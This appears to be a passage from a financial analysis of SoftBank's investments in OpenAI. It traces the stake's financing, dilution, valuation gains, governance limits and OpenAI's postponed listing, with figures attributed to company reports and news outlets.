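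SoftBank's loan-to-value ratio had fallen to 17.0% by the end of March 2026, according to SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*, where Goto calls the year's financing "entirely manageable". But the group's interest-bearing debt had risen to ¥24.7 trillion from ¥18.0 trillion a year earlier, according to its *Financial Report 2026* (2026). The ratio fell because Arm and OpenAI had become more valuable, so it could rise just as quickly if their value dropped.

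### Borrowing against OpenAI

SoftBank's next step was to use its OpenAI stake to raise money. Goto said in February 2026 that this had "meaningful potential", and compared it with the money SoftBank had raised against Arm before Arm went public.

In August SoftBank disclosed a $10 billion loan from a group of global lenders. In *Masa Son doubles down on AI bets*, Hoffman (2026) wrote that the loan was secured by SoftBank's OpenAI stake, part of which SoftBank had bought with money from many of the same lenders. Hoffman added that Son had earlier borrowed against Alibaba and Yahoo, but that those were profitable businesses.

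SoftBank calls the borrowing a "loan using OpenAI shares", but Singh writes in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that the shares are not formally pledged. The stated collateral is the borrower's cash account, and lenders would not automatically get OpenAI shares in a default. But if the shares lose a significant part of their value, the borrower may have to add cash or repay the loan, which could drain SoftBank's cash when it is hardest to replace.

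SoftBank needed the new loans mainly because it kept investing. It arranged a $40 billion bridge facility in March 2026, largely to pay for its next commitment to OpenAI, and Goto planned to refinance most of it by borrowing against SoftBank's holdings. In September SoftBank secured a further loan of $11.87 billion for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Lenders were evidently still willing to lend, though SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% that week in a wider sell-off of AI stocks.

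### SoftBank's credit in late 2026

An analyst on the February call said credit rating agencies had recently described SoftBank's room for more debt at its current rating as quite limited. Goto said the company was in close contact with S&P and was trying to show how OpenAI could strengthen SoftBank's credit, but that the decision was up to the agencies. By November, SoftBank's rating was BB+, one step below investment grade, according to *孙正义，又悬了* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, which does not name the agency. Huxiu also reported that LTV was back at about 20% and that SoftBank had issued $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds and other debt.

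SoftBank's shares fell sharply in November. On the 10th, the company reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion ($7 billion) for July to September. The loss included $3.7 billion in charges after SoftBank changed its plans for buying power-generation equipment for US data centers, according to Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The shares fell 14.5% on 20 November, to about a third of their June peak. Dow Jones' *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) reported that on the 25th they were down another 15% at ¥2,692, the lowest since July 2025. Other Asian chip and AI stocks also fell sharply that day, so the drop did not reflect concerns about SoftBank alone.

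SoftBank's LTV depends on the value of what it owns, so the fall in Arm's shares the night before affects it, while a fall in SoftBank's own share price does not. Arm shares also secure SoftBank's largest margin loan. In February, that loan was $20 billion against a stake worth $115 billion, so Arm's shares would have had to fall a long way to threaten it. Refinancing is the more immediate concern, because the bridge facility matures in March 2027 and SoftBank must repay or replace whatever is still outstanding by then.

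## The payment on 26 December and the stake it bought

SoftBank paid $22.5 billion in December for about 7.5% of OpenAI, which raised its total stake to about 11%. It paid the price set in March, although other investors had since valued OpenAI at nearly twice as much. SoftBank therefore had a large paper gain on the purchase before it paid.

### Proof of the payment

According to PYMNTS, CNBC reported on 30 December, four days after the payment, that SoftBank had made a final payment of $22 billion to $22.5 billion the week before, citing unnamed sources. Other outlets ran the story the same day. Reuters' *SoftBank has completed its $40 billion investment in OpenAI, CNBC reports* adds no sources of its own. eWeek's *SoftBank Completes $40B OpenAI Deal After Months of Buildup* (2025) describes SoftBank as having "confirmed" the payment, but it also relied on CNBC. The articles of 30 December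 therefore rest on a single report from unnamed sources.

SoftBank announced on 31 December that it had paid the $22.5 billion on 26 December, US time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contributed a comment to the announcement. He didn't mention the money, but OpenAI is unlikely to have taken part if it hadn't received it.

According to SoftBank Group's *Investor Briefing* (2025), Vision Fund 2 had invested $12.2 billion in OpenAI by the end of October 2025. SoftBank Group (2026) put the cost of the holding at about $35 billion in its briefing for the quarter to March 2026. The increase of about $23 billion is consistent with the $22.5 billion payment in December.

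### Who paid the $41 billion

OpenAI received $41 billion, of which $30 billion came from SoftBank ($7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion in December) and $11 billion from co-investors. SoftBank described the co-investors' part as "oversubscribed and upsized", meaning that they offered more than the planned $10 billion and the deal was enlarged to accommodate it.

Several reports wrongly credited SoftBank with the whole $41 billion. The Reuters story by Sriram, Misra and Hu on 31 December opened with SoftBank completing "a $41 billion investment", but gave the correct split further down. Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank lifts OpenAI stake to 11% with US$41bil investment* (2025) makes the same mistake in its headline and gives the correct split in the text. The size of the stake also rules out the larger figure, because $41 billion would have bought 13.6% of OpenAI at the March price, and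 SoftBank reported only 11% even with its other purchases included.

Reports also differ on the earlier instalments. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025) dates SoftBank's $7.5 billion to November, but SoftBank paid it in April. eWeek, following CNBC, gives the earlier amounts as $8 billion and $10 billion. The first is probably SoftBank's $7.5 billion rounded up, and the second is probably the $10 billion that co-investors had planned to contribute.

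SoftBank hasn't published the dates of the co-investors' payments, but they had supplied $2.5 billion by the end of May. A CNBC story that SoftBank Group cited in November as a source for OpenAI's July revenue was about OpenAI raising $8.3 billion. If that money was part of the same round, the co-investors had already paid about $10.8 billion of their $11 billion, and nearly everything OpenAI received at the second closing came from SoftBank.

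### How SoftBank got to 11%

SoftBank announced its 11% stake without showing the calculation, but its other documents make it possible to get close.

The March deal accounts for most of SoftBank's stake. OpenAI's pre-money valuation was $260 billion, and $41 billion of new money brought the post-money valuation to $301 billion. SoftBank's $30 billion was 10% of that total. The December payment bought about 7.5% of the company, and the April payment about 2.5%.

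The remaining percentage point came from purchases outside the March deal. In February 2026 SoftBank put its total investment since September 2024 at $34.6 billion, which leaves $4.6 billion after the $30 billion. Vision Fund 2 had invested $2.2 billion of this before the March agreement, and SoftBank Group dated another $2.5 billion to August and October 2025. (These add up to $4.7 billion because of rounding.)

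SoftBank Group later broke down the same money by type. The fund had bought $0.5 billion of newly issued equity at a pre-money valuation of $150 billion and made $4.2 billion of "secondary" investments at various prices. In a secondary purchase, the buyer pays an existing holder, such as an employee, so OpenAI receives nothing. Some of SoftBank's holding consisted of units in a vehicle for OpenAI employees.

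SoftBank has not published the prices of its secondary purchases, so outsiders can't calculate its total stake exactly. At a valuation of $500 billion, $4.6 billion would buy 0.9% of OpenAI, and at $300 billion it would buy 1.5%, which would bring SoftBank's total to between 10.9% and 11.5%. SoftBank bought some of its shares at a lower valuation than $300 billion in 2024, which would raise the total, while any shares OpenAI has since issued to employees would lower it.

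SoftBank's reported gain on OpenAI provides another way to estimate its stake. Bridge and Nussey reported that the total gain was $19.8 billion at the end of December. Adding the $34.6 billion cost makes the holding worth $54.4 billion, which is 10.9% of $500 billion, the valuation that SoftBank Group lists for December 2025. This estimate is rough because it isn't clear whether the $500 billion included SoftBank's December payment. If it didn't, the stake would be 10.4%.

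### Where the gain came from

The $500 billion valuation came from an October 2025 sale in which employees sold existing shares to investors. SiliconANGLE put the sale at $6.6 billion. SoftBank Group compared the $500 billion valuation with its "entry valuation" of $260 billion for the second closing, which confirms that the December payment was made at the March price.

That difference explains almost all of SoftBank's gain. In December SoftBank paid $22.5 billion for 7.5% of OpenAI. That stake was worth about $37 billion at the October valuation, so the paper gain was about $15 billion. The same calculation for the April payment gives about $5 billion, and the two gains add up to roughly the $19.8 billion SoftBank reported.

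SoftBank had agreed to the price nine months earlier and would have owed the same money if OpenAI's value had fallen, so it would be misleading to call this a discount that OpenAI gave SoftBank in December. OpenAI's business also grew quickly between the agreement and the payment. Its annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscription income over a full year, rose from $5.5 billion in December 2024 to $13 billion in July 2025, according to figures SoftBank Group compiled from the press and its own earlier results.

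The $500 billion valuation deserves some caution because the October sale covered only about 1.3% of the company, and the price of a small block of shares is not always a good guide to the value of the rest. SoftBank was also buying existing shares that month, so its bids probably helped set the price. Investors bought in at a much higher valuation a few months later, which suggests that $500 billion was not inflated by the standards of the market at the time.

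### Gains before the cash

SoftBank accounts for its OpenAI stake at "fair value through profit or loss". Every quarter it estimates the stake's value and reports any change as a profit or loss, even if it has sold nothing. If a holding bought for $10 billion is worth $15 billion at the end of one quarter and $12 billion at the end of the next, SoftBank reports a $5 billion profit and then a $3 billion loss.

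SoftBank booked gains on the December purchase before paying for it. It recorded a $12.8 billion gain on OpenAI in July to September 2025, and more than $6 billion of that was on what SoftBank Group called its "upcoming investment".

SoftBank had a binding agreement to buy into OpenAI at a fixed price, so the agreement itself became valuable when the market value rose above that price. Similarly, a contract to buy a house for $260,000 is worth something if similar houses start selling for $500,000.

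The timing was still early, because OpenAI had not completed its recapitalization by the end of September, so the full second closing was not yet certain. The share sale that SoftBank used as its benchmark did not close until October. Both the recapitalization and the share sale were complete by the time SoftBank presented the results in November.

The gains greatly increased SoftBank's net profit, which rose fivefold to ¥3.17 trillion in April to December 2025, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group’s Net Profit Grows Fivefold in April-Dec* (2026). OpenAI accounted for ¥2.80 trillion of the ¥4.22 trillion in investment gains, or about two thirds. SoftBank Group reported ¥7.3 trillion in investment gains for the year to March 2026, of which ¥6.6 trillion came from the Vision Funds.

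These OpenAI gains are unrealized, meaning SoftBank has not sold the holding and has received no cash from its rise in value. The gains help SoftBank borrow, but it would report losses if OpenAI's valuation fell.

### What the stake lets SoftBank decide

SoftBank's announcements and briefings about its OpenAI investments do not mention a seat on OpenAI's board, an observer who attends board meetings without voting, or a veto over OpenAI's decisions. SoftBank Group told its investors that the OpenAI Foundation "continues to control OpenAI Group".

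The OpenAI Foundation controls who sits on OpenAI's board, so however many shares SoftBank owned, it could not buy the right to elect a director without the Foundation's agreement.

The investment agreements are not public, so SoftBank may have rights it hasn't announced. Investors in preferred shares often negotiate access to financial information, or the right to block changes that would harm their class of shares. SoftBank would have had good reason to tell its shareholders about a board seat, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it doesn't have one. The silence is weaker evidence that it has no board observer or narrow veto, which a company could easily leave out of a short announcement. The accounting doesn't show whether SoftBank has such rights, because investment funds can hold even influential stakes at fair value.

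SoftBank probably has more influence over OpenAI through their business dealings than through its shares. Singh reported that OpenAI has long-term leases for SoftBank-backed data centers in Texas and Ohio. At the Ohio site, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is expected to build and own an eight-gigawatt complex and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Being a landlord on that scale gives SoftBank some bargaining power, but OpenAI has some too because SoftBank needs it to pay the rent.

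### The 2026 investment

On 12 February 2026, an analyst asked whether SoftBank would at least try to keep its current share of OpenAI. According to SoftBank Group, Goto replied that the company had not decided how to manage its "approximately 11% ownership stake". Eight days later, SoftBank's board approved investing another $30 billion in OpenAI.

The new agreement split the money into three payments of $10 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. SoftBank made the first two payments on 1 April and 1 July, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

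SoftBank made the last payment on 1 October, bringing its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, the Chinese business news site 每经网 reported in *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). By then, SoftBank had repaid and cancelled the bridge facility it arranged for these payments, so it no longer has to refinance that loan by March 2027.

| SoftBank's purchases | Amount | Pre-money valuation | Share of OpenAI bought |
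|---|---|---|---|
| New equity, 2024 | $0.5 billion | $150 billion | about 0.3% |
| Secondary purchases, to October 2025 | $4.2 billion | varied | not published |
| First closing, April 2025 | $7.5 billion | $260 billion | about 2.5% |
| Second closing, December 2025 | $22.5 billion | $260 billion | about 7.5% |
| Three payments, April–October 2026 | $30 billion | $730 billion | about 3.5% |

The percentages in the table do not add up to 13% because OpenAI issued new shares in each funding round, which made SoftBank's earlier purchases a smaller part of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in the 2026 round, which took its valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion. SoftBank's 11% therefore shrank to 11% × 730/852, or about 9.4%. Its new $30 billion investment bought another 3.5%, for a total of 12.9%.

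The same dilution had reduced the 7.5% of OpenAI that SoftBank bought for $22.5 billion in December to about 6.4% by October 2026, although the stake was worth far more by then.

SoftBank would have needed to supply only 11% of the round, or about $13.4 billion, to keep its 11% stake. More than half of the $30 billion therefore went toward increasing that stake.

The shares SoftBank bought in the 2026 round were expensive compared with the ones it already had. Before the round, it had paid $34.6 billion for 11% of OpenAI, so it would have broken even with the company worth about $315 billion. Afterwards, it had paid $64.6 billion for 13%, which raised its break-even point to about $500 billion. OpenAI's valuation is still well above that, but a fall that would once have left SoftBank with a profit could now leave it with a loss.

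### What the stake is worth now

SoftBank valued its holding at about $80 billion at the end of March 2026, against a cost of about $35 billion. The gain for January to March alone was more than $25 billion, which SoftBank attributed to OpenAI's strong growth and the new funding round. SoftBank was supplying about a quarter of the money in that round, so it helped set the price that produced its own gain. The rest came from investors such as Amazon and Nvidia, which makes the valuation more convincing than if SoftBank had been the only buyer.

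The latest reported value of SoftBank's stake is $99.6 billion, at the end of September 2026. SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion by then, leaving an unrealized gain of about $45 billion, Singh wrote. The gain was also about $45 billion in March, so the stake's value had since risen by roughly the $20 billion SoftBank invested between April and September.

The $99.6 billion is about 11.7% of $852 billion, close to the share SoftBank should have owned after two of its three payments. SoftBank was probably still valuing its stake at the price from the funding round. At that price, the October payment would bring the stake to about $110 billion.

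### OpenAI's plans to list

A stock market listing would give the stake a public price, but OpenAI has postponed it. On 8 June 2026 the company said it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that the company wanted a valuation of up to $1 trillion and could list as early as September.

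In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that the company would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Dina (2026) also reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that OpenAI's losses were widening and that its rival Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. By 1 December the listing was expected in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

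OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, EconoTimes reported. SoftBank's 13% would be worth about $160 billion at the new valuation, but OpenAI has not completed the round, so the $1.25 trillion is still an asking price. Even the lower valuation is well above the $852 billion that SoftBank seems to have used in September, so the cut does not by itself mean SoftBank will have to report a loss.

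If OpenAI lists, SoftBank's preferred shares will convert into common stock and SoftBank will lose its liquidation preference. But it could then sell its shares on the open market, probably after a waiting period of some months, as is usual for large shareholders.
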